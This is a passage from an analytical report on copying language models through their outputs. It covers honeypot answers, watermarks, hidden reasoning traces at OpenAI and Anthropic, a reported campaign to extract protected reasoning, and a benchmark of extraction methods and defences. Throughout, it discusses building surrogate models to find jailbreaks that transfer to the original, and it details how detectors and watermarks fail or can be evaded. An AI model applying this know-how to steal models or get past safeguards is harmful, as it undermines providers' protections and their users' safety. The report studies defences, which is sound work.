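The copies kept more than half of the gains they would have made without the defence, even though ten wordings of the same question are close to ideal conditions for it. The researchers acknowledge that a copier who worked out how the provider groups prompts could weaken the defence further.

The defence does nothing against someone building a surrogate from one account, because the guarantee covers that account too. The 1,000 prompts that helped Mu and colleagues attack GPT-3.5 Turbo would get ordinary answers. The defence would probably also have little effect if a broad set of harmless prompts were spread over several accounts, since few of the prompts would share a topic.

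### Honeypots

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) try to waste the copier's queries on true but useless facts, such as details of obsolete medical theories. They built networks of these facts, each covering 1,500 topics. When a session looks suspicious, the provider adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to each answer. An automated copier that takes its next question from the previous answer will ask about that topic, and the reply will mention more such topics.

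In tests on GPT-4.1 covering medicine, finance and law, this lowered the copy's agreement with the target by an average of 6.2% without reducing accuracy for legitimate users. Agreement measures fidelity, so it is more relevant to a surrogate attacker than a maths score, but the effect is small. The trap also works only if the copier follows leads in the answers, so it would not catch one who uses a fixed set of prompts, as Angell and colleagues did.

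The suspicion score could easily flag ordinary heavy users. It rises with long questions, words such as "explain", and the number of queries in a session. With Dai and Dong's settings, a question counts as long at eight tokens. Even without using any of the suspicious words, someone whose questions all reach that length would cross the threshold after about 36% of the query budget the provider assumes a copier has, which is the 358th question if that budget is 1,000. The harm to such a user is mild, because the added sentence is true and the rest of the answer is unchanged.

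### Marks that a copy inherits

A provider can also mark its answers so that it can recognise a model trained on them. In a typical watermark, a secret key selects some of the vocabulary at each step, and the target picks those tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but a copy may learn the same bias.

Diao and colleagues summarise several such schemes. Sander and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text keeps statistically detectable traces of the watermark, even when only a small part of its training data is watermarked. Another scheme hides a wave-like signal in the sampling process, and a 2026 method, antidistillation fingerprinting, chooses tokens that leave a fingerprint in the copy. Most of these schemes change the target's output distribution, so they have a downside for users. Javaheri and colleagues add that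 subtle patterns in text often don't survive rephrasing.

To test for a mark, the provider needs enough text from the suspected copy. Suppose the key selects half the possible tokens at each step, so that selected tokens make up 50% of unmarked text, and a copy has inherited a slight preference for them and uses them 52% of the time. In 10,000 tokens of the copy's output, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the difference is four standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. In 200 tokens, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the same difference can't be distinguished from chance.

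When a competitor sells access to a copy, the provider can collect as much output as it needs to check for a mark. Someone who built a surrogate to find jailbreaks has no reason to let anyone else use it, so the provider sees only the finished attack prompts. These are usually short, and their wording may come from an automated search rather than from the surrogate. A mark would help only if the surrogate leaked, investigators seized it, or the attacker had used a copy that someone else published.

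Even a clear result doesn't prove that a developer queried the target. People post AI-written text online, and a developer who trains on web pages could pick up the mark from there.

### Whether a worse copy makes worse attacks

The results above measure the copy's accuracy, its test scores or its agreement with the target. None come from developing an attack on a spoiled copy and trying it on the original, so they don't show whether these defences would reduce transfer.

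The older evidence gives reason to doubt that making a surrogate less accurate makes it less useful for attack. Papernot and colleagues' least accurate traffic-sign surrogate was at least as useful for attack as the others, and in Mu and colleagues' experiments the starting model mattered more than the number of answers it trained on. A defence that lowers a surrogate's maths score by ten points could leave it just as useful for finding jailbreaks.

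Spoiled answers could still reduce transfer if they make the copy less similar to the target, since Angell and colleagues found that similar models share weaknesses more reliably. But if the provider alters everyone's answers, the attacker will also face the altered model, and a copy of it may be a better guide to its weaknesses than one would expect from the copy's maths score.

The defences also mostly spoil long chains of reasoning, which is the wrong part of the answer for this purpose, because the surrogates that improved transfer learned from answers to general instructions. Savani and colleagues note that a provider can aim antidistillation sampling at any ability it can measure, but they tested it only on maths. A direct test would be to train some surrogates on altered answers and others on unaltered answers to the same harmless prompts, then compare how well the attacks from each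 worked on the target.

### Altering answers in secret

Providers could reduce the harm to customers by altering answers only for suspected copiers, without telling them, as the US agencies advise. The benefit depends on how often the suspicion is right. In the earlier hypothetical example, the detector flagged about 1,000 innocent customers along with 90 attackers.

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the target's accuracy by about five percentage points. If each of those 1,000 customers asked 100 similar questions, together they would get about 5,000 more wrong answers. They would still pay full price and have no reason to check the answers more carefully than before. A customer who loses an account can appeal or switch services, but one who gets subtly worse answers may use them in a program, a school lesson or a medical decision.

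Researchers are at particular risk because running a standard test from several accounts can look like extraction, and one of Khilar's detectors classified it that way. If the provider then altered the answers, the researcher would publish wrong scores for the model. In a safety evaluation, the researcher could miss a real danger or report one that ordinary users never encounter.

The argument for secrecy is that a warning helps the copier. A copier who learns that an account is under suspicion can discard the recent answers and switch accounts, but otherwise may spend weeks training on bad data. The possibility of altered answers could also make copiers distrust everything they collect. However, Jiang points out that copiers can check answers to maths and programming problems and might work out which defence a provider uses. A determined copier may therefore discover the altered answers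 before an innocent customer who isn't looking for them.

Telling users about the alterations also helps the provider find the detector's mistakes, because users who were wrongly flagged can complain. If users don't know, they won't appeal, and the provider may go on believing that most of its suspicions are correct. A general notice in the terms of service would be more honest than complete secrecy, but customers still wouldn't know whether to trust a particular answer.

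The case for secretly altering answers is strongest when the answers remain true, as with honeypot sentences. It is weak when the provider knowingly makes answers less accurate, because a detector may flag many innocent people and these methods have shown little protection against copies that adapt. An open refusal at least lets the user look elsewhere. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions stopped a rival developer from copying its skills in that field, although such refusals also turn away legitimate security researchers.

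Diao and colleagues recommend that providers offer approved access, without shared seeds, to researchers who need many accounts. Researchers would need a similar exemption from secret alterations, but they can't ask for one if they don't know the alterations exist.

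## Hiding reasoning traces at Anthropic and OpenAI

A provider can also leave its answers unaltered but withhold the reasoning trace, the text a model writes as it works through a task before answering. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of its models' traces, and Anthropic restricts access to Claude's. In autumn 2026, both companies published figures on how much the traces help someone copy a model and how well their new protections work.

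### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

When a question takes many steps to work out, a model trained on a short answer has to learn to go straight from the question to the result. A reasoning trace breaks this into small steps, each of which follows fairly easily from the one before. Here is an invented example for the question "What is 37 × 46?"

| What the copier collects | Text |
|---|---|
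| Answer | 1,702 |
| Summary of the trace | Split 46 into two parts, multiplied each by 37 and added the results. |
| Trace | 37 × 40 = 1,480. 37 × 6 = 222. 1,480 + 222 = 1,702. Check: 1,702 ÷ 37 = 46. |

A model trained on thousands of such answers may memorise them or learn an unreliable shortcut, while training on the traces can teach it a procedure that works on new numbers. The summary names the procedure but leaves out the intermediate results.

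Traces of harder tasks also contain material that never reaches the customer. A model fixing a bug may start with the wrong file, run a test and switch to another, but the customer receives only the corrected code. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* argues for protecting traces partly because they can reveal information withheld from the final answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls traces a prime target in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Jiang's experiment supports this, at least for maths, where removing the reasoning from the target's answers cut the copy's score by more than half. For a one-step question, such as the capital of France, a trace would add very little.

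### Students trained on traces and on summaries

On 20 November 2026, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI reported an experiment on how much hiding the exact trace matters. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, an Astra-class model carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. The report says OpenAI then trained two students (models that learn from another model's output), both starting from the same model. One learned from the summaries that customers can see and the other from the exact traces.

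OpenAI gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs used in browsers. These are the scores when OpenAI let the students reason for longest, up to about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count:

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces | Difference in points |
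|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |

The exact traces gave a clear advantage here, but not when the students had fewer tokens for reasoning. After reinforcement learning, and with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on exact traces. One plausible explanation is that the latter had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

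OpenAI concluded that large quantities of exact traces, even from authorised work, teach skills that a copier can apply well beyond that work, and that protecting the traces limits how much capability a copier gains. The experiment supports the second conclusion for long tasks, but it used only one starting model and one training procedure. OpenAI says it will test others. Exact traces are also longer than summaries, so the student that learned from them probably trained on more text, which may explain some of its advantage. The table also omits the starting model's scores, so it doesn't show how much either student learned from its teacher.

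Anthropic ran a similar comparison on programming. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%.

In both companies' experiments, the summaries were still useful for training. After reinforcement learning, OpenAI's summary-trained student reached 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Anthropic's reached 89%. The shortfall would matter to a company trying to match a frontier model, but one that is far behind might be satisfied with what its model can learn from summaries.

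Javaheri and colleagues doubt that hiding exact traces achieves even that much. In September 2026 they reported that simple attacks using data easily obtained from the APIs of the time improved a copy's reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden trace. They concluded that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for a copier to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that the advantage of exact traces survived reinforcement learning. The results may differ partly because of how much further training the copier does. OpenAI describes its further training as light, yet on SEC-bench Pro it raised the summary-trained student's score by 29 points, leaving it only 8 points behind the student trained on exact traces. More training might close that gap, although the gap on ExploitBench grew.

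### The July campaign against OpenAI

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped a coordinated campaign to extract protected reasoning from its models. The activity began at a low level on 1 July and gradually increased, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from about 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

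At the peak, users averaged only about two matching requests per day, so a limit on each account would not have helped. The figure of 16,000 requests isn't directly comparable to the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators, because it covers only two days and includes only requests that fitted the extraction pattern. It also counts attempts, as 日本時事新聞 points out, so it doesn't show how much reasoning the operators obtained.

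OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, one of the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February. Outsiders can't check this attribution. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for it and declined to provide more "for security reasons". Anthropic had at least listed the kinds of evidence it relied on in February.

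According to OpenAI, the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to customers' stored conversations. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to the company in August. OpenAI said that other developers' models were also vulnerable, and shared information with the Frontier Model Forum and similar groups. It banned the accounts, fixed the flaw, tightened its controls on new accounts and expanded its network monitoring.

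OpenAI considered the activity consistent with distillation, so the campaign is evidence about copying a model's capabilities. OpenAI did not report that anyone used the reasoning to develop attacks on its models.

### What the companies measured

Both companies now restrict how their APIs handle stored reasoning, run classifiers to detect attempts to extract it, and close groups of accounts that seem to be working together. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse such attempts while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation.

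To test the result, OpenAI had six AI models play the attacker. They saw only what an outside customer sees and adjusted their approach based on the replies. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports the same four figures.

| Reasoning the attack tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
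|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These reductions are very large, but they come from OpenAI's own tests. The two columns differ in both the model and its safeguards, so they don't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI has begun adding some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra, and retesting that model would help separate the two effects.

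The rates also depend on how inventive the six attackers were. OpenAI described the method behind the July campaign as novel, and a test can't measure resistance to a method that none of its attackers tries. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and repeat them whenever they change their defences. This should stop old weaknesses from returning, but it can't rule out new ones.

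Anthropic measured real traffic instead. On 12 October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it said early evidence suggested that the data distillers harvest had fallen by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, quotes the same result as a number of reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The range is wide, because distillers would still get ten times as much data after a 90% cut as after a 99% cut.

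This measurement is useful because it covers real operators with money at stake, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. The total also falls when an operator moves from Claude to another provider. Anthropic warns that distillers will turn to less protected models if other companies don't adopt similar defences.

Anthropic also describes the result as a reduction of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation". This description is too broad if the evidence is a count of reasoning tokens, because training on Claude's final answers is also distillation.

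The number of closed accounts is a better measure of the companies' effort than of their success. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands every week, and the number rose considerably over the summer. The increase could reflect better detection, more distillers, or the same distillers opening new accounts.

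### What the protections cost customers

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which it describes as close to the rate for the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. That is low, but at 0.1%, software that sends 1,000 requests a day would have one wrongly blocked per day on average, and a single block can interrupt a long automated task. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across customers. Most will probably never see one, while a tutoring company whose product constantly asks Claude to explain its steps might see many.

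Customers may have to pay for those errors. On 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard has a false positive rate below 0.1%. 许 explains that the charge is meant to make repeated extraction attempts more expensive. Accounts that keep trying also face tighter usage limits. Most legitimate customers will pay a trivial amount, but the few whose ordinary work keeps triggering the classifier would be charged repeatedly for Anthropic's mistakes.

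OpenAI's document gives no false positive rate, as 日本時事新聞 notes. This makes the drop from 54.0% to 0.2% hard to evaluate, since a system that refused every request would score 0%. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep answering normal requests for explanations, but without that rate customers can't tell how often they refuse such requests.

Some developers have had to change their software because, with OpenAI's newer models, editing an earlier part of a conversation makes the API discard the reasoning that came after it. Programs that use a model for long tasks often make such edits, for instance by replacing old messages with a summary or shortening a tool's output. The model then has to redo the discarded reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding new messages without altering old ones. It also provides a function that shortens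 a conversation while keeping the later reasoning.

Anthropic introduced a similar restriction, called preserved thinking, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation history that Claude works from. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers had to update their integrations.

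OpenAI has also revised its usage policies. The new version, in force since 20 November, forbids using OpenAI's models to write, grade or select training data for a model meant to replace them. Anyone who resells direct access to the models now needs OpenAI's approval first, though a company that only builds them into a feature of its own app does not.

A suspected distiller can also lose access altogether. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) reports an anonymous complaint posted on the forum Hacker News on 24 November. The writer said Anthropic had accused their company of collecting Claude's answers to train a model and had given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to the post, the company trains no models, and automated tests that it ran whenever it changed its AI settings probably triggered the accusation.

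The complaint is unconfirmed. The writer did not publish Anthropic's message or reply to questions, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. The story is plausible, since Khilar found that routine testing can look like extraction. If it is true, the 0.1% figure would not include it, because that figure covers only blocked requests. Anthropic has not published an error rate for accusations against customers.

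Customers also can't inspect the reasoning they pay for. In a developer's blog post, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that people who run AI agents need the full trace to see when one is going wrong. O'Shei concedes that traces aren't always reliable, but says they are often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and that spotting this early can prevent a destructive action. OpenAI already withheld exact traces before November, so the new protections enforce an existing restriction more strictly. The objection is still reasonable, because a summary may leave out the sentence that would have worried the customer, who usually knows better than OpenAI what the agent was supposed to do.

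Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. It points out that providers have a reason to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive.

### Final answers and attacks on the original

Neither company's figures show whether hiding reasoning traces makes it harder to build a surrogate for finding jailbreaks. The student experiments measured programming and cybersecurity skills, and the extraction figures measure how much reasoning can be extracted. Nobody developed attacks on both a student trained on exact traces and one trained on summaries, then compared how many from each worked on the original model.

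Angell and colleagues and Mu and colleagues improved transfer using surrogates of models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models did not write a separate reasoning trace before answering, so the surrogates had no hidden traces to learn from. A provider can't hide final answers from an attacker without also hiding them from customers, because those answers are what it sells.

Hiding reasoning traces could still make surrogates of newer models worse guides to their targets' weaknesses. A reasoning model may consider in its trace whether a request is safe before it refuses, and the refusal the customer sees may reveal little of that reasoning. A surrogate trained only on final answers might then imitate the refusals without learning what triggers them. But the older surrogates improved transfer even though they had seen few refusals.

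The new classifiers wouldn't catch this kind of attacker either, because they detect attempts to obtain reasoning, and the attacker only collects a few thousand ordinary answers.

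## A 2026 benchmark of attacks and defences under equal conditions

A surrogate attacker may need only a few thousand ordinary answers. Earlier studies each used their own models, prompts and scoring, so it is hard to tell how good a copy those answers produce. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark from October 2026, compares six extraction methods and ten defences in one set of experiments. The attacker sees only the target model's text output. Two of the benchmark's researchers had developed the MMD detector, one of the ten defences, and one of the two had also worked on one of the extraction methods.

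### Six ways to copy the same model

To compare the attacks, the researchers used Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) as the target and started every surrogate from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). Most of the defence experiments used Qwen 2.5 models instead, with a 72-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter surrogate that had not been instruction-tuned beforehand.

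The benchmark tested attacks using 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries, though most results are for 1,000. Four-fifths of the prompts in the shared pool came from real users' conversations with chatbots, and the rest from 11 public sets of maths, science, general knowledge and common-sense questions.

| Method | Prompts | What the surrogate learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Shared pool | The target's full answers |
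| Model Leeching | Shared pool, put into a template | Only the final answer, cut out of the target's text |
| QEDKS | Generated, with follow-up questions | The target's full answers |
| LoRD | Shared pool | The target's answers and the surrogate's own attempts |
| SODA | Shared pool | Pairs of answers, with the target's marked as better |
| GAD | Shared pool | Scores from a second model that tries to tell the surrogate's answers from the target's |

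SeqKD is the simplest method and the closest to what Angell and colleagues did with their 52,000 prompts. Model Leeching is Birch and colleagues' method.

Capability is the average accuracy on six public tests. To measure fidelity, the researchers gave the surrogate and the target the same 3,000 open-ended prompts and compared their answers using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. They rescaled the score so that identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. They also measured repetition, the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one. If each word is a token, "The cat sat down the cat sat down" contains five four-token sequences, one of which is a repeat, so it scores 0.2.

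These are the results at 1,000 queries:

| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Model Leeching nearly ties for the best accuracy but has the lowest fidelity. Its surrogate is trained only on short answers, so it learns to give short answers. If asked which gas plants absorb, the target might write a paragraph about photosynthesis, while the surrogate would write "carbon dioxide". That answer is correct but scores low on fidelity because it is so unlike the target's.

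The accuracy tests barely reflect the difference, because in five of the six the surrogate writes nothing and is scored on which of the listed options it gave the highest probability. The sixth test, GSM8K, consists of word problems that require a written solution. Model Leeching scored 77.5% on it, the lowest of the six methods and 7 points below SeqKD. Its scores on the multiple-choice questions offset this gap.

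Fidelity here also differs from the measure used by Jagielski and colleagues, which was the share of matching answers. A surrogate that imitated the target's style but got the facts wrong could do well on BERTScore. Neither measure shows whether the surrogate refuses the requests that the target refuses, which matters most to someone looking for jailbreaks.

### Equal conditions, unequal training

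The low scores for GAD and LoRD are weak evidence against those methods, because the benchmark did not train them as their inventors had.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced GAD in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained its second model for one full pass through the data before the main training. Without that preparation, one of their surrogates did slightly worse than it did with SeqKD. In the benchmark, this preparation lasted ten steps.

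Liang, Ye and colleagues introduced LoRD in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024). They set the number of training rounds to 512, while the benchmark used one, though the two may count rounds differently.

SODA's tie with SeqKD also has a mundane explanation in how the benchmark implemented SODA. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the worse answer in each pair from the untrained surrogate. The benchmark took it from the finished SeqKD surrogate and then continued training that surrogate. Chen and colleagues had tried something similar, replacing the worse answers partway through training with new ones from the partly trained surrogate. This lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.7 points, apparently because the new answers were no longer clearly worse than the target's.

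### More queries without a better copy

The researchers tested four of the methods at all three budgets.

| Method and measure | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD, accuracy | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| SeqKD, fidelity | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA, accuracy | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| SODA, fidelity | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching, accuracy | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% |
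| Model Leeching, fidelity | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS, accuracy | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| QEDKS, fidelity | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

A hundred times as many queries raised accuracy by half a point for SODA and lowered it for the other three methods. Differences that small may be noise, because the average has a standard error of about half a point with tests of this size. In a separate experiment with the same pair of Llama models, the researchers trained another SeqKD surrogate on 1,000 answers, and it scored 58.3% instead of 61.1%, a gap they don't explain.

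The fall in fidelity for SeqKD and SODA at 10,000 queries is too large to dismiss as noise. Repetition also rose, from 0.12 to 0.46 for SeqKD and 0.41 for SODA, so many answers probably got stuck in loops. Accuracy held up because a model that can't finish a paragraph can still choose between listed options. The two falls should count as one result, since SODA's surrogate started as SeqKD's and would have inherited the fault.

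The researchers kept each method's training settings fixed across budgets, so more answers also meant more training. SeqKD updated its surrogate's weights three or four times at the smallest budget and about 300 times at the largest. They always kept the final version, even if an earlier one was better. The results therefore don't establish that 10,000 answers make a worse copy than 1,000.

Ye and colleagues provide a useful check on the benchmark because they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on 200,000 of GPT-5-Chat's answers, 20 times the benchmark's largest budget. They saved the surrogate regularly during training and kept the highest-scoring version whose answers weren't too long. GPT-4o graded the surrogate's answers on a scale where 50 means as good as GPT-4o's own.

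| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 46.9 |
| Llama after SeqKD | 49.7 |
| Llama after GAD | 50.3 |
| GPT-5-Chat, the target | 51.7 |

SeqKD improved the surrogate here, so a large number of answers doesn't by itself make a surrogate worse. The drop in the benchmark more likely comes from the training settings, although the targets and scoring also differed.

These scores also suggest that accuracy stayed flat because the Llama model was already within five points of GPT-5-Chat before training on any of its answers. The benchmark gives no score for the untrained surrogate, but it probably performed about as well as the copies trained on 100 answers. All four of those copies had nearly the same fidelity, including Model Leeching's, which had not yet learned to clip its answers. If the surrogate started at about 60% accuracy and 0.34 fidelity, 1,000 queries added almost nothing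 to either.

The benchmark's Llama surrogates may also have had unusually little to learn because they came from the same model family as the target. Angell and colleagues found that training a model on the answers of a larger model from the same family hardly changed how similar the two were.

Other work has found the same pattern. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that more imitation data brought little improvement on a range of tests and sometimes lowered scores, while a larger starting model steadily helped. On narrow tasks, a few queries can be enough for large gains. Liang and colleagues raised a Llama model's score on a test of everyday physics from 62.2% to 78.5% using 64 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 82.8%. They generally used fewer than 100 queries per task because further ones made little difference.

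### Choosing better questions

In *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better queries help more than extra ones, using 500 queries to GPT-4.1 about medicine and finance. Their method, which the benchmark calls QEDKS, finds the important terms in a field from the target's answers, then asks the target what each one means, what kinds there are, what it does and what it belongs to. It favours questions on which the surrogate seems unsure, and follows up on answers that cover too much at once.

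They compared it with two alternatives that used ordinary exam-style questions. Model Leeching simply asked them, while EvoKD chose their order according to the surrogate's uncertainty. These are average accuracies over six tests, three in each field:

| Queries | Llama surrogate, 8 billion parameters | Gemma surrogate, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 50.3% |
| 500, EvoKD | 60.7% | 58.3% |
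| 500, Model Leeching | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| 500, QEDKS | 64.5% | 63.3% |

GPT-4.1 averaged 74.8%. Unlike the benchmark, this study includes the untrained surrogate, so the gain from the queries can be measured. It was 12 to 13 points for QEDKS. Ordinary questions provided 70% to 80% of that gain, and better ones added the remaining 2 to 4 points.

Better questions also saved queries, though fewer than the paper suggests. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the Llama surrogate reached 59.5% after 150 queries. Li and colleagues say this beats both Model Leeching and EvoKD at their full budgets, but in their own results it beats only Model Leeching (58.1%), not EvoKD (60.5%).

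The same method came fourth of six in the benchmark, where its accuracy fell slightly as the budget grew. The benchmark tested general ability instead of medicine or finance, so there was less of a gap to close. It also ran the method without choosing questions based on the surrogate's uncertainty. When Li and colleagues removed the feedback that guides this choice, accuracy on MedQA fell from 62.0% to 58.9%, barely ahead of Model Leeching.

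All of this is evidence about stealing knowledge. Li and colleagues scored mostly classification tasks and didn't use any surrogate to attack GPT-4.1.

### Detectors and natural prompts

Three of the ten defences look only at incoming queries. The researchers split the traffic into batches of 50 and measured how many each detector flagged.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
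|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT, which looks for similar pairs of queries | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of generated questions but almost none of the batches from the shared pool. The generated questions were easy to recognise because about half followed a fixed template and nearly all the others followed up on an earlier answer. Most of the pool's prompts came from real people.

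The false positive rates are nearly meaningless because the test included only four ordinary batches. A detector that wrongly flags half of all ordinary batches would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four. The small batches may also have made detection harder, because Liu and colleagues designed MMD for windows of 1,500 prompts. But an attacker limited to 1,000 prompts would never fill such a window.

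Building a surrogate from broad, harmless prompts is roughly comparable to SeqKD. The benchmark therefore supports Khilar's result on real conversations, where detectors also missed most campaigns that used everyday instructions.

### Spoiled answers

The next three defences alter the target's answers so that a copy learns less from them. The researchers trained Qwen surrogates on altered and unaltered answers to the same 1,000 queries.

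| Accuracy of the copy | SeqKD | SODA | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered answers | 57.6% | 57.7% | 63.3% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| DOGe | 56.6% | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| Trace rewriting | 57.3% | 57.1% | 62.6% |

Only the combination of antidistillation sampling and QEDKS had a clear effect. It lowered the copy's accuracy by 3.5 points and its fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074. The other changes were all about a point or less, and two were improvements.

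The researchers attribute the pattern to how each method uses the answers. A simpler explanation is that most of the copies had learned too little for a defence to spoil. Even when trained on unaltered answers, the SeqKD copy had a fidelity of −0.019, about what two unrelated texts would score. QEDKS trained its copy much more aggressively, and that copy resembled the target most. Without scores for the untrained Qwen model, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

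The benchmark doesn't report how the alterations affected the target's own answers, so it gives no estimate of the harm to customers. Jiang measured that harm for simpler edits and found that paraphrasing lowered the target's score on a programming test by 9% to 12%, because the rewriting sometimes broke the code.

### Marks that disappeared and marks that were never there

Three more defences hide a statistical mark in the answers and later test suspected copies for it. At 1,000 queries, none reliably distinguished copies trained on marked answers from copies trained on unmarked ones.

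Antidistillation fingerprinting detected essentially nothing in any copy. The scheme that hides a wave-like signal gave uninformative scores close to zero, and its highest score was for a copy trained without any marked answers.

The third defence uses a kind of watermark that Sander and colleagues had found to leave lasting traces. Its test gives a p-value, which should be the probability that a model never trained on marked text would show a trace at least this strong by chance.

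| Copy | p-value after unmarked answers | p-value after marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The p-values in the last row seem to show a conclusive match for both the marked copy and the copy trained on unmarked answers. A provider that relied on them could accuse a developer who had never used a marked answer. The test evidently reacts to something else in the copy's writing, so a provider would need to try it on many innocent models before trusting it.

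A thousand answers may contain too little marked text to leave a trace, and a competitor would collect far more. The result is more relevant to a surrogate attacker, who may need only a thousand.

The last defence, DuFFin, needs no mark. It gives both the suspected copy and the target 508 multiple-choice questions and counts how often their answers agree. The three copies agreed with the target on 25% to 47% of the questions, while four models that the researchers treated as unrelated agreed on 28% to 71%. A randomly chosen copy ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated model only 17% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison was unfair to DuFFin, though, because three of the "unrelated" models were smaller members of the target's Qwen family.

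### Rewriting the answers

An attacker who suspects a watermark can rewrite the answers before training on them. The researchers returned to the Llama models and used SeqKD to test two kinds of rewriting, automatic paraphrasing and translation into French and back.

Rewriting weakened one mark. The p-value for the watermark in the table above rose from 0.309 to 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after translation, compared with 0.901 for a copy trained without marked answers. But 0.309 was already too high to be convincing evidence of copying, so the attacker would have gained nothing by raising it. The other two marks had left no usable trace to remove.

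The cost to the copy was much clearer.

| Answers used for training | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 56.3% to 60.3% | 0.325 to 0.377 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 56.1% to 56.7% | 0.140 to 0.173 |
| Marked, then translated | 48.6% to 51.1% | 0.035 to 0.088 |

Paraphrasing at least halved the copy's fidelity, and translation nearly eliminated it. The loss from paraphrasing would matter little to a thief who only wants correct answers. Lost fidelity could matter more to someone who needs the copy to behave like the target, if similar wording is related to shared weaknesses. An attacker who keeps the surrogate private also has little reason to rewrite anything, since the provider never gets to examine the copy.

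### No attack on the target

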